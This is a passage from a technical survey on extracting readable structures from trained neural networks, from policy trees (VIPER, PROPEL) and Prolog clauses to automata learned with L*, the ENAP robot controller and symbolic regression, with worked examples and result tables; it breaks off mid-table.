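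On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. The tree played from seven measurements, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas the original network played from the screen image. A simpler version of Pong took 31 nodes, and a cart-pole task took three for a perfect score. Running with a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" was much harder to compress, and its tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

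### What a solver can prove about a tree

The main purpose of VIPER was formal verification, in which a program proves that a policy has a property in every case, not only the tested ones. A tree suits this well because each path is a short list of linear conditions.

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a frictionless box and the player must keep it from reaching the floor. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always gets back there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies each time it returns. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices as one large logical formula and used Z3, a program for solving such formulas, to search for an exception.

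Although the extracted tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a poor action and added one node at the top to override it. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

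The other proofs cover less. For the cart-pole tree, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. Proving that a controller returns the pole to rest required a new tree with a different teacher, and that proof holds only close to the upright position. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they calculated only how far the measurements could change before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A neural network verifier, run on a network that used the same measurements, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

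### A program that guides its teacher

VIPER's teacher never changes, so the tree inherits its faults. If the language of the student can't express the teacher's strategy, the copy may also be far worse than another program in the same language. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, let program and network improve each other. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps:

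- **Update.** Keep the program π fixed and train a network f to correct it. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number.
- **Project.** Search for a new program that imitates h, with DAgger's relabelling. This program becomes π in the next round.

If the program sets a steering angle of 0.30 in some state, the network's correction is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, then h steers at 0.35. PROPEL then fits the next program to imitate h. It needs the network because there is usually no gradient for improving a program directly. The program keeps the network's training stable, since a small λ limits how far the combined policy can move from the program. The program therefore both describes h and guides f, although PROPEL builds this guidance into the policy and adds no penalty to the loss.

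Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One program it found for the accelerator fits on two lines. It sets a target engine speed of 0.45 if the car is within 0.011 of the middle of the track, and 0.39 otherwise. A standard feedback controller then works out how hard to press the pedal. The table shows median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs and the share of runs that crashed.

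| Policy | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 402.9 (0%) |
| Network alone | 78.8 (24%) | 101.1 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| Program that imitates the network | 108.3 (24%) | 163.3 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 (24%) | 110.6 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 93.7 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

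The two methods that imitate a finished network crashed exactly as often as the network. PROPEL's programs and trees crashed much less often and were faster than their counterparts. PROPEL's programs also did better on unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues tested all 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, and the programs usually finished a lap in 10 pairings, while the networks usually did so in two.

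This success came partly from PROPEL's starting point, a hand-written controller that was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started from a trained network instead, the resulting controllers failed on several tracks.

### Neural policies as Prolog programs

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, July 2026) converted neural policies into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical clauses. The Prolog engine tries the clauses in order, and the first one whose conditions hold determines the action. Clauses can contain variables, so "move in direction D if D leads to the key" covers all four directions, whereas a decision tree over coordinates would need a separate branch for each situation.

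The main test was a small grid world with two rooms, in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to ask the network for its preferred action in every one. A greedy search then built the list clause by clause, favouring clauses that covered many states and usually matched the network. One of the resulting programs begins roughly like this:

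1. If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
2. If you are standing on the key and the door is shut, pick up the key.
3. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
4. If you are next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.

A last stage edits the list and keeps each edit only if it raises the expected reward. Garrido-Merchán could calculate this reward exactly because the world is small.

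For programs distilled from fully trained networks, six clauses were enough to reach the best possible reward in all 15 runs, which was slightly higher than the networks' reward. When the networks' training had stopped early, the first version of the program did worse than the network in 10 of 15 runs. After at most two edits, 14 of the 15 programs reached the best possible reward and the other came very close.

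The edited programs are better policies but worse explanations of the network. They matched the early-stopped network's preferred action in only about 71% of the states the network visited, and the editing stage is not designed to raise that figure. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful clone.

The repairs do show a benefit of readable rules. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the faulty lists to the language model Claude, which identified a condition that left the agent stranded if it stood next to the door without the key. Claude wrote four new clauses, and all four passed the exact test. Random search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per list to reach the same optimum.

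A similar task tested whether the programs work on grids of other sizes. Programs extracted on an 8 × 8 grid, with a median of nine clauses, did as well as the network on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Trees that used absolute coordinates had over 350 leaves and scored zero on both new sizes. Trees that used the same relations as the Prolog programs, such as "facing the key", transferred as well as the programs, so transfer depended on the vocabulary rather than on the choice between tree and program. Garrido-Merchán wrote that vocabulary by hand. It includes a shortest-path search, which solves much of the task but isn't counted in the nine clauses.

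### The cost of cutting space into boxes

Many control problems are described only by measurements such as angles and speeds, so the clauses become threshold tests like "angle below 0.2 and speed above 1". Garrido-Merchán divided the range of each of the d measurements into B intervals, which produces a grid of Bᵈ boxes, and assigned a single action to each box.

Such rules can match a network more closely when B is larger. Suppose two measurements lie between 0 and 1, all pairs of values are equally likely, and the network acts whenever the measurements add up to at least 1. With B = 10 there are 100 boxes. The diagonal boundary cuts ten of them in half, and the rules are right throughout the other 90, so they are wrong on 10 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 5% of cases. With B = 100, the error falls to 0.5%.

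Garrido-Merchán proves this in general. Under mild conditions on the network's boundary and on the states it visits, the best rules at resolution B differ from the network in at most a fraction C/B of cases, where the constant C grows with the size of the boundary. For a slanted boundary, the error cannot shrink faster than 1/B.

The drawback is that the number of boxes the boundary crosses grows in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹. At B = 12, that is about 1,700 boxes for four measurements (d = 4) and 36 million for eight, up to a constant factor. Garrido-Merchán presents this as a lower bound on the number of rules, but the proof only bounds the number of boxes, and one rule can cover many boxes. If the boundary depends on only two of the eight measurements, about B rules are enough. The number of rules may therefore grow exponentially when many measurements matter together, but it won't necessarily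 do so for every network.

In the experiments, the student again played while the network labelled its states. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Measurements | Network | Rules at B = 2 | Rules at B = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 490 | 210, with 9 clauses | 480, with about 120 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 6 | −84.3 | −87.2, with about 12 | −84.7, with about 85 |
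| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 221 | −201, with about 20 | 155, with about 300 |

Acrobot was easier to convert than CartPole despite having more measurements, so the number of measurements only partly explains the difficulty. The nine CartPole clauses agree with the network in about 90% of states and read like a textbook description of balancing, yet they almost never keep the pole up long enough. On LunarLander, imitation without relabelling crashed the spacecraft at every resolution, even as its agreement with the network rose.

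Averaged over all resolutions, VIPER's ordinary decision trees scored 76 points more than the clause lists on CartPole and 14 more on Acrobot.

### Rules for every layer

TREPAN, VIPER and the Prolog conversion all query the network for answers, and the structures they produce need not resemble anything inside it. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) instead follows the network layer by layer and produces an answer set program, a set of logical rules from which a solver derives conclusions. In such a program, "not p" holds when nothing makes p true.

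The method starts at the output and works backwards. It learns a small tree that predicts the output from the values in the last hidden layer. Each threshold test in that tree then becomes something to predict from the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. For a small network that computes exclusive-or, the result amounts to this:

- The output is 0 if unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.372. Otherwise it is 1.
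- Unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.372 if unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- Unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

These rules suggest that the network gets its answer by detecting the two cases in which the inputs are equal. They also imply that overwriting unit 1 in layer 1 with 0.5 should make the output 1 whatever the inputs are. Trieu and Son did not test such interventions, so the causal faithfulness of their programs is unknown.

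Trieu and Son tested the method on two artificial data sets with ten features. When the answer was the exclusive-or of two features, the networks were right on 95–96% of cases and the programs on 93–94%. When the answer depended on three features, the networks were right on 90–92% and the programs on 81–83%. Their measure of fidelity compares these accuracies, so it does not show how often program and network gave the same answer.

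The program grows in proportion to the size of the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye. Instead, they counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules. In a program from a network with 128 hidden units, only a few appeared often, so they trained a new network with just 10, which was as accurate as the large one.

### Structures too large to read

If a program grows linearly with the network it is distilled from, the program for a language model with billions of weights would be too long for anyone to finish reading. VIPER's larger trees have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distinguish explainability from interpretability, which is the stricter standard. A VIPER tree is explainable because, for any state, one can list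 the tests that led to the action, but a deep tree is not interpretable because a person can't work through the whole of it to predict what it will do.

The 769-node tree for Pong still explains a good deal by the weaker standard. It is at most 16 questions deep, so anyone can check a single move in a minute or two. An ordered list of clauses is harder to check. Clause 200 applies only if the first 199 don't, so a reader who wants to know why it fired also has to rule out all of those.

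Some of a distilled tree's size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, still don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. A better vocabulary can reduce size further, as the comparison of nine clauses with 350 leaves for the same door-and-key task shows, but it moves some of the complexity into definitions that readers must also understand.

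In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) distil networks that plan delivery routes into a set of short programs, which a language model writes and revises. Every program is readable, and editing the programs improved the results on unfamiliar problems. However, a small neural network still decides how much weight each program gets at each step, so that part of the distilled model is not a readable program.

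The best argument for large structures is that a solver can check them even if nobody can read them. Bastani and colleagues chose trees for this reason, and a tree's size hinders the solver Z3 much less than it hinders a human reader. Size still slows the solver somewhat, as their robustness check took over ten times as long on DAgger's tree for Pong as on VIPER's smaller one. Verification also needs a precise statement of what should never happen and, for most properties, a model of the environment.

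A proof about a tree applies only to that tree, so if the network stays in use, it may still fail in cases that the proof rules out. To benefit from the proof, one has to run the tree instead of the network, and then the tree's performance matters more than how well it explains the network. Such a replacement would lower the score by about 4% on half-cheetah, and by 30% on LunarLander with the best Prolog rules.

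## Finite-state machines extracted from a network and used to train one

The trees and clause lists in the previous section choose an action from the current input alone. This isn't enough when the right action also depends on earlier inputs. A robot arm hovering over a block may be about to pick it up or may have just put it down, and the camera image can look the same in both cases.

A finite automaton, or finite-state machine, handles such tasks by keeping track of a state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The automaton accepts the string if it is in an accepting state after reading it.

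An automaton that accepts exactly the strings of a's and b's without two a's in a row needs three states: "no two a's in a row so far, and the last letter was not an a", "no two a's in a row so far, and the last letter was an a", and "two a's in a row have occurred". The first two are accepting. Another a moves the automaton from the second state to the third, which it never leaves.

These three states follow from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two histories are equivalent, and belong to the same state, if adding the same continuation to both always gives two allowed strings or two forbidden ones. Here "b" and "abb" are equivalent, but "b" and "ba" are not, because adding an "a" gives "ba", which is allowed, and "baa", which is forbidden. A language is a set of strings, and the smallest automaton that recognises it has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. If there are infinitely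 many groups, no finite automaton can recognise the language. Languages that a finite automaton can recognise are called regular.

### Learning a machine from queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) finds the smallest automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher that knows the language:

- **Membership query:** is this string in the language?
- **Equivalence query:** is this automaton correct? If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

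L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a history and each column to a continuation, and the cell records whether the history followed by the continuation is in the language. Histories with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them. The upper part of the table holds the histories that define states, and the lower part holds the same histories with one more letter. L* can build an automaton from the table when it has two properties:

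- **Closed:** every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part, so every transition leads to a known state.
- **Consistent:** if two histories in the upper part have the same row, their rows are still the same after both receive the same extra letter.

For the language without two consecutive a's, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The upper part starts with only the empty string, and the only column is "add nothing". The empty string, "a" and "b" are all in the language, so all three rows read "yes". The table is closed and consistent, and it gives a machine with one state that accepts everything.
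2. The teacher rejects this machine and returns the counterexample "aa".
3. L* moves "a" and "aa" to the upper part. The empty string and "a" still have the same row, "yes". But with one more a they become "a", which is allowed, and "aa", which is forbidden. The table is now inconsistent.
4. L* adds the continuation that exposed the difference, "a", as a second column.

| History | Add nothing | Add "a" | State |
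|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | 1 |
| a | yes | no | 2 |
| aa | no | no | 3 |
| b | yes | yes | 1 |
| ab | yes | yes | 1 |
| aaa | no | no | 3 |
| aab | no | no | 3 |

The three rows in the upper part are now all different, and every lower row matches one of them. These three rows give the three states described above, and the teacher accepts the machine. The process took two equivalence queries and membership queries on eleven different strings.

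Each counterexample makes L* add at least one state, and the machine never grows larger than the smallest correct one, so L* must finish if the language is regular. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of this in _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_. Their proof shows that L* finishes with a machine no larger than the smallest correct one if the teacher's counterexamples are always genuine. To guarantee that the machine is correct, the teacher must also never approve a wrong one.

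The second requirement, answering equivalence queries, is the difficult one in practice. Engineers use L* to model smartcards and network protocols, where they can answer membership queries by running the system. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a program and an automaton are equivalent, so these applications only approximate equivalence queries (Fica and Otop, 2025, *Active Automata Learning with Advice*). Fica and Otop reduce the number of queries by letting a person state some facts beforehand, such as that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once.

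### A recurrent network as the teacher

A recurrent network also reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a state, but its state is a vector of real numbers. The obvious way to turn it into an automaton is to divide the space of possible vectors into regions and treat each region as a state. In 1996, Omlin and Giles did this by dividing the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ regions. Other researchers clustered the vectors a network produced, which gave smaller automata, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

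In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use the network as the teacher for L*. Membership queries are easy, because the network can classify any string. For equivalence queries, they divide the network's state space into rough regions and refine the division only when necessary. They explore the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel, one letter at a time, until the two conflict.

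Suppose the empty string and "a" lead to the same region, but the proposed automaton puts them in states 1 and 2. The automaton is the smallest of its kind, so some continuation must separate these states, in this case another a. The program therefore gives the network "a" and "aa". There are two possible outcomes:

- **The network disagrees with the automaton**, for instance by accepting "aa". That string is a counterexample, and L* has to revise the automaton.
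- **The network agrees with the automaton.** The network itself then distinguishes the two histories, so the region is too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. But the automaton and the network may still differ somewhere even if the search finds no conflict. This teacher therefore meets the first of Mascherbauer and Aichernig's requirements but not the second. In one of 54 trials on random languages, the search ended too early, with a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. In 36 trials, the final automaton accepted exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

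The method worked very well on small languages. It recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars, standard test languages that need automata of at most five states, in under two seconds. From nine networks trained on random languages that need ten states, it extracted eight automata of 10 or 11 states and one of 155. Their average fidelity was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 letters. On the same networks, the equal-interval method often produced more than 60,000 states and still had no transition for most long strings.

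### Errors that the test set missed

The method also found mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

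Such errors make the extracted automata much larger:

| Training task | States in the smallest correct automaton | States in the extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 7 | 118 |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | 6 | 441 |

Both networks scored 100% on their training and test sets, and both extractions ran out of time after 400 seconds. The 441-state automaton agreed with the list network on every training string and every sampled string. The correct six-state automaton would also agree with the network on every training and test string, since the network got all of those right. Ordinary fidelity scores therefore can't distinguish the two automata. The counterexamples do distinguish them, because they include unfinished lists that the network accepts, such as an opening bracket, one item and two commas.

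L* has no penalty like λ that would let it accept a few disagreements in exchange for a much smaller machine. Every state in its automaton reflects a difference in the network's answers, so a network with many small irregularities produces a machine too large to read. For the email network, the best machine after three minutes had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. A person who wants to know what a network mostly does would do better with the six-state machine and a list of exceptions.

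Some networks also learn languages that aren't regular. To recognize strings of balanced brackets, a finite automaton needs a new state for every depth of nesting. On two networks trained on such strings, L* proposed machines that were correct to depth one, then two, then three, and reached depth eight before time ran out. With random sampling in place of the equivalence search, it reached only depths two and three. One of these networks also accepted an unbalanced string. Weiss and colleagues note in an extended version of the paper that some recurrent networks can count, so a finite automaton may be unable to represent what they have learned. A program with a counter doesn't have this limit, and a later section describes the conversion of recurrent networks to Python code.

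### Nested structures and transformers

A more powerful grammar can also handle nesting. In a visibly pushdown grammar, each symbol is always an opener, a closer or neither, and every opener needs a matching closer. Two rules are enough to describe balanced brackets of any depth. A balanced string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string.

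An earlier method for extracting such grammars, VPL*, had to read the internal state of a recurrent network. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) changes it to a method that needs only yes-or-no answers, so it also works on transformers. The new method represents each string as a tree, in which an opener branches into its contents and its closer, and runs a version of L* that works on trees.

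For equivalence queries, they draw random trees and compare the proposed machine's answers with the recorded ones. At the i-th equivalence query, the sample size is

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2).

If no sampled tree reveals a difference, the program accepts the machine. The formula ensures that the chance of ever accepting a machine that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such trees is at most δ. For their transformer experiment, da Silva and Yovine set ε and δ to 0.05, which means about 74 trees for the first query and about 14 more with each query after that.

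The guarantee covers only trees from the sampling distribution, which in this experiment were random trees of limited depth, so it gives no bound for deeper nesting or for the strings that users would type. It also applies to the recorded answers, which can differ from the model's. VPL* records "no" for every string with unmatched brackets, without querying the model, because no visibly pushdown grammar could accept such a string.

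This shortcut hid a serious fault in a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. When Da Silva and Yovine tested it, VPL* extracted exactly the correct two-rule grammar. But when they gave the model the 78 unmatched strings that came up during the run, it accepted 33 of them. They then changed the learner to use the model's actual outputs for such strings. In this longer run, the model accepted 9,535 of 12,001 unmatched strings, and the tree automaton grew from 2 states to 53.

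The learner chooses which strings to try, so these figures don't estimate how often the model accepts unmatched strings. But a single accepted unmatched string proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with these openers and closers describes the model exactly. The two-rule grammar described this transformer very poorly, even though it described balanced brackets perfectly and the transformer's task was to reject unbalanced ones.

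A weighted automaton, which assigns a number such as a probability to each string, is a natural target for extraction from transformers that generate text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal conversion of such transformers to weighted automata, but the conversion takes so much computation that nobody has yet run it on a real-world model.

### Training with a machine in mind

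All these methods take the trained network as it is. If the aim is a good machine rather than an explanation, one can also train the network to be easier to convert. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, did this for transducers, which are automata that write output as they read input. For example, a transducer can turn the verb "run" and the tags for third person, singular and present into "runs".

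Ginn and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output, with a penalty on updates that increase the differences between state vectors. The penalty tends to group the vectors into a few clusters, which become the transducer's states. If a cluster contains conflicting transitions for the same symbol, the program splits it.

They compared the results with transducers that linguistics students had written by hand, which takes an expert about forty hours per language. On nine of 22 languages, the extracted transducer's accuracy was within five percentage points of the hand-written one's. On some others the extracted transducer was much less accurate, such as Tagalog, where it scored 38% against 78%. For Cebuano the two were equally accurate, but the extracted transducer had 280 states and the hand-written one had 30.

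The method did worse at predicting pronunciation, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. A network that processes a word from left to right must output the sound of the c in "cat" or "cent" before it receives the next letter.

An automaton can also provide a network's starting weights, as rules did in KBANN. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, did this with state-space models, recurrent networks whose state changes by simple addition and multiplication:

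x(t+1) = A x(t) + B μ(t), with output y(t) = C x(t).

To encode an automaton, Fishell and colleagues give the vector x one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. A is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The input μ marks the combination of current state and incoming symbol, and B holds the change to x that each combination causes. In the machine for strings without two consecutive a's, state 1 is (1, 0, 0). Reading an a in state 1 adds (−1, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1, 0), or state 2. C gives the output for the current state. They then replace the zeros in the matrices with small random numbers and train the network as usual.

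They tested this on arbiters, controllers that decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. The starting automaton described an ordinary arbiter. The new task added a limit that depended on all grants since the start, which no finite automaton can track. Before training, the automaton's weights gave an accuracy of only 10–50%. But networks that started from these weights reached 90% accuracy an average of 243 passes through the data sooner than networks that started from random weights. On one task with five clients, the network started from the automaton was almost perfect after 300 passes, while the one started from random weights was at 60% after 950. The encoding needs an input for every combination of state and symbol, and some of the larger cases ran out of memory.

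Fishell and colleagues also examined a network that had learned an automaton's behaviour from random weights. The network reproduced every test sequence perfectly, but in a two-dimensional plot of its state vectors, the groups for different automaton states overlapped. They conclude that training does not recover the automaton's structure. However, groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full space. Ginn and colleagues cite a 1996 proof that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its states to match the automaton. Replacing one state vector with another from the same supposed group, and checking whether the later outputs stay the same, could help settle the question.

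### ENAP: a state machine from robot demonstrations

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extract a state machine from recordings of a robot, use it to train a controller, and then extract the state machine again. Their method, ENAP, starts from about 400 demonstrations for each simulated task and 25 for each task on a real robot. The demonstrations include camera images, joint positions and the action taken at every time step, but no labels for the stages of the task.

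L* needs discrete symbols, so ENAP first uses an encoder network to turn each observation into a feature vector. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups similar vectors without being given the number of groups, and each group becomes a symbol. For example, one symbol might cover the moments when the gripper is just above a block.

A small recurrent network then summarises the history of symbols and actions up to each moment as a vector h, and learns to predict the next action and symbol. An additional loss pulls successive vectors together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes, so that each stage of the task forms its own cluster.

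ENAP's version of L* works on these vectors:

1. **Membership queries.** The program looks up every recorded moment whose vector is similar to that of a known state, and retrieves what happened next. If the next vector resembles no known state, it becomes a new state. This replaces the test for a closed table.
2. **Transitions.** For each state and symbol, the program counts how often each next state followed and averages the actions taken.
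3. **Equivalence queries.** The program runs test demonstrations through the machine. The machine passes if, for each demonstration, some path matches the symbols and comes close to the actions. Otherwise, the shortest part that fails is the counterexample, and its histories become new states.
4. **Pruning.** The program merges neighbouring states that belong to the same stable stage.

The result is a probabilistic Mealy machine. A Mealy machine's output depends on both its state and the current input, and in a probabilistic one, the same state and input can lead to several next states.

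Pan and colleagues illustrate the process on a grid with two demonstrations. Both follow the same path to square 9. One then goes down and then right, while the other goes right and then down, and they meet again on square 14. The first machine covers only the start of the path. After three counterexamples, the program's machine branches at square 9 and rejoins at square 14.

The guarantees of L* do not apply to ENAP. L* relies on a teacher that can classify any string, whereas ENAP learns from recordings, which don't show what would have followed an action that nobody demonstrated. L* assigns two histories to the same state if no continuation in its table separates them. ENAP does so if their vectors are similar enough, so the number of states depends partly on the similarity threshold.

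### How the machine guides the controller

The average action for a state and symbol is too crude to insert a peg into a hole. ENAP uses it as a base and adds a correction from a second network, called the residual network:

action = base action + π(state, features, base action).

If the machine's average action in the "lower the gripper" stage is to move 2 cm down, and the peg is slightly off centre, the residual network might add a 3 mm move to the left. The controller then observes the next symbol and moves to a successor state that accepts that symbol, choosing the most probable one if there are several.

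A good machine depends on good features, and the best features depend on the task. Gradients can't pass through the clustering step, so ENAP alternates between two stages, much as PROPEL alternates between a program and a network:

- **Relearn the machine.** Keep the encoder fixed, cluster the features again, retrain the recurrent network and extract a new machine.
- **Retrain the policy.** Keep the machine fixed, and train the residual network and the encoder to reproduce the demonstrated actions.

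In the second stage, the loss also has a term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its cluster. This is a case of the general term μ · D, since it trains the encoder to keep to the machine's symbols. Each repetition of the two stages goes from a machine to a trained network and back to a machine.

### ENAP's results

Pan and colleagues tested two simulated tasks that require precision. In DualStackCube, a robot stacks two coloured cubes in either order, and in PegInsert, it puts a peg into a hole. OpenVLA and π₀ are large vision-language-action models, which produce robot actions from images and written instructions. The oracle is a small policy, trained with specially designed rewards or motion planning, that serves as a near-ideal reference.

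| Policy | Parameters (millions) | DualStackCube | PegInsert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 64 | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 46 | 73.6% | 53.1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 114 | 41.2% | 31.1% |
| OpenVLA | 7,652 | 69.8% | 42.3% |
| π₀ | 3,289 | 73.4% | 51.6% |
| ENAP with a general image encoder (DINOv2) | 23 | 76.0% | 63.2% |
| Oracle | 3.0 | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| ENAP with the oracle's encoder | 2.7 | 98.8% | 85.6% |

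With the general encoder, ENAP beat every policy except the oracle, including models over a hundred times its size. Its lead was 2.4 points on the cubes, within the reported margins of error, and 10 points on the peg.

The other comparisons are with π₀.₅, a newer model fine-tuned for the real robot, and with FLOWER, a pretrained vision-language-action model. For FLOWER, Pan and colleagues extracted a machine from the model's internal features. They tested it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of long tasks. In the fixed sequence, the robot rotates a block, pushes another, moves a slider, flips a switch and turns on a light. In the hierarchical task, later steps depend on earlier ones, since the robot has to open a drawer before it can put a block inside.

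| Task | Compared with | Its success rate | ENAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking Lego bricks (real robot) | π₀.₅ | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Sorting cans by colour (real robot) | π₀.₅ | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Moving a clothes hanger (real robot) | π₀.₅ | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| CALVIN, all five stages in a fixed sequence | FLOWER | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| CALVIN, all five stages of the hierarchical task | FLOWER | 15.9% | 28.2% |

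The real-robot percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so they probably come from 17 trials per task. On the can task, that would be 16 successes against 13, a difference that could easily be luck. The gaps on the other two tasks are more convincing.

On CALVIN, the ENAP version had 571 million parameters, compared with FLOWER's 947 million. It reuses FLOWER's encoder but replaces its action generator with the finite-state machine and a small residual network. On the hierarchical task, another model, MDT, scored 21.9%, which was higher than FLOWER, so ENAP led the best competitor by about six points. FLOWER ran from its published weights, while ENAP trained on recordings of these particular tasks, so some of the gain may come from specialised training rather than the machine.

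### The machine or the residual network?

These scores don't show how much the state machine contributes. The residual network receives the base action as an input, so it could learn to subtract that action and substitute its own. The controller would then work just as well with a useless machine. Pan and colleagues varied the similarity threshold and the losses for the recurrent network, and performance was best with a medium threshold and all the losses. They did not test the state machine or the residual network alone.

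The success rate depends heavily on the encoder. Replacing the general encoder with the oracle's raised it by about 23 points on the cubes and 22 on the peg, far more than ENAP's lead over its competitors. The oracle's encoder had already learned from a policy that almost always succeeds.

The best evidence that the machine helps comes from tasks with more than one right answer, such as MultiGoalPushT, where the robot has to push a T-shaped block to either of two targets. The demonstrations come from a mix of two specialist policies. An ordinary network tends to average conflicting actions, which can push the block towards neither target, whereas a machine can give each route its own states. ENAP reached one of the targets in 94% of trials, and the best of the other policies did so in 50%. But ENAP again used an encoder from policies that could already do the task.

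The machine also makes some behaviour easier to follow. When a Lego brick didn't fit, the controller stayed in the "Align" state and tried again until the image matched the next stage. The machine's diagram shows this loop, although the demonstrations had no label for a retry.

A more direct test would be to keep the encoder and the residual network but reduce the machine to a single state. If the success rate hardly fell, the machine would be contributing little to it. Another test would be to overwrite the state during a run, for instance from "Align" to "Grasp", and see whether the robot starts to grasp.

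Even if the machine turns out to matter, other machines could describe the same task. Pan and colleagues extracted different machines for PegInsert from different encoders, and judged a machine by how well the resulting controller performed. When they gave the Lego task six starting positions, the machine had three branches because it grouped positions that looked and moved alike.

ENAP finds only numbered clusters and states. A GPT language model gave the states names, such as "Hold", based on representative examples from each cluster. The controller never uses the names, so a wrong name would not lower the success rates. To check a name, a person would have to compare it with examples from the whole cluster, including those far from its centre.

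## Equations and world models recovered from trained networks

A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, so it can only approximate quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a planet. An equation can describe such a quantity in a few symbols. Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of numbers, which can be measurements of the world or the recorded inputs and outputs of one part of a trained network.

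### Evolving a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best a and b. Symbolic regression has to find the form as well. SymTorch leaves this to a program named PySR, whose evolutionary search Tan and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Pick a few formulas from a population at random and compare them on accuracy and simplicity. The best one usually wins.
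3. Copy the winner and alter the copy by changing, adding or removing a symbol, or by swapping a part with another good formula.
4. After a round of such contests, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants.
5. Now and then, move some formulas to another population.

PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting its symbols. The formula 4.9 × t × t has a complexity of five because it contains one constant, two occurrences of t and two multiplication signs. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity, and the formulas that are more accurate than every simpler one form a Pareto front. The front shows the trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, so users don't have to choose the penalty λ in advance.

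Suppose someone drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen at many moments during the first three seconds, with an average error of 10 cm. An invented front might look like this:

| Complexity | Formula for the distance in metres | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | – |
| 3 | 10.4 × t | 4.3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 4.9 × t × t | 0.100 | 1.88 |
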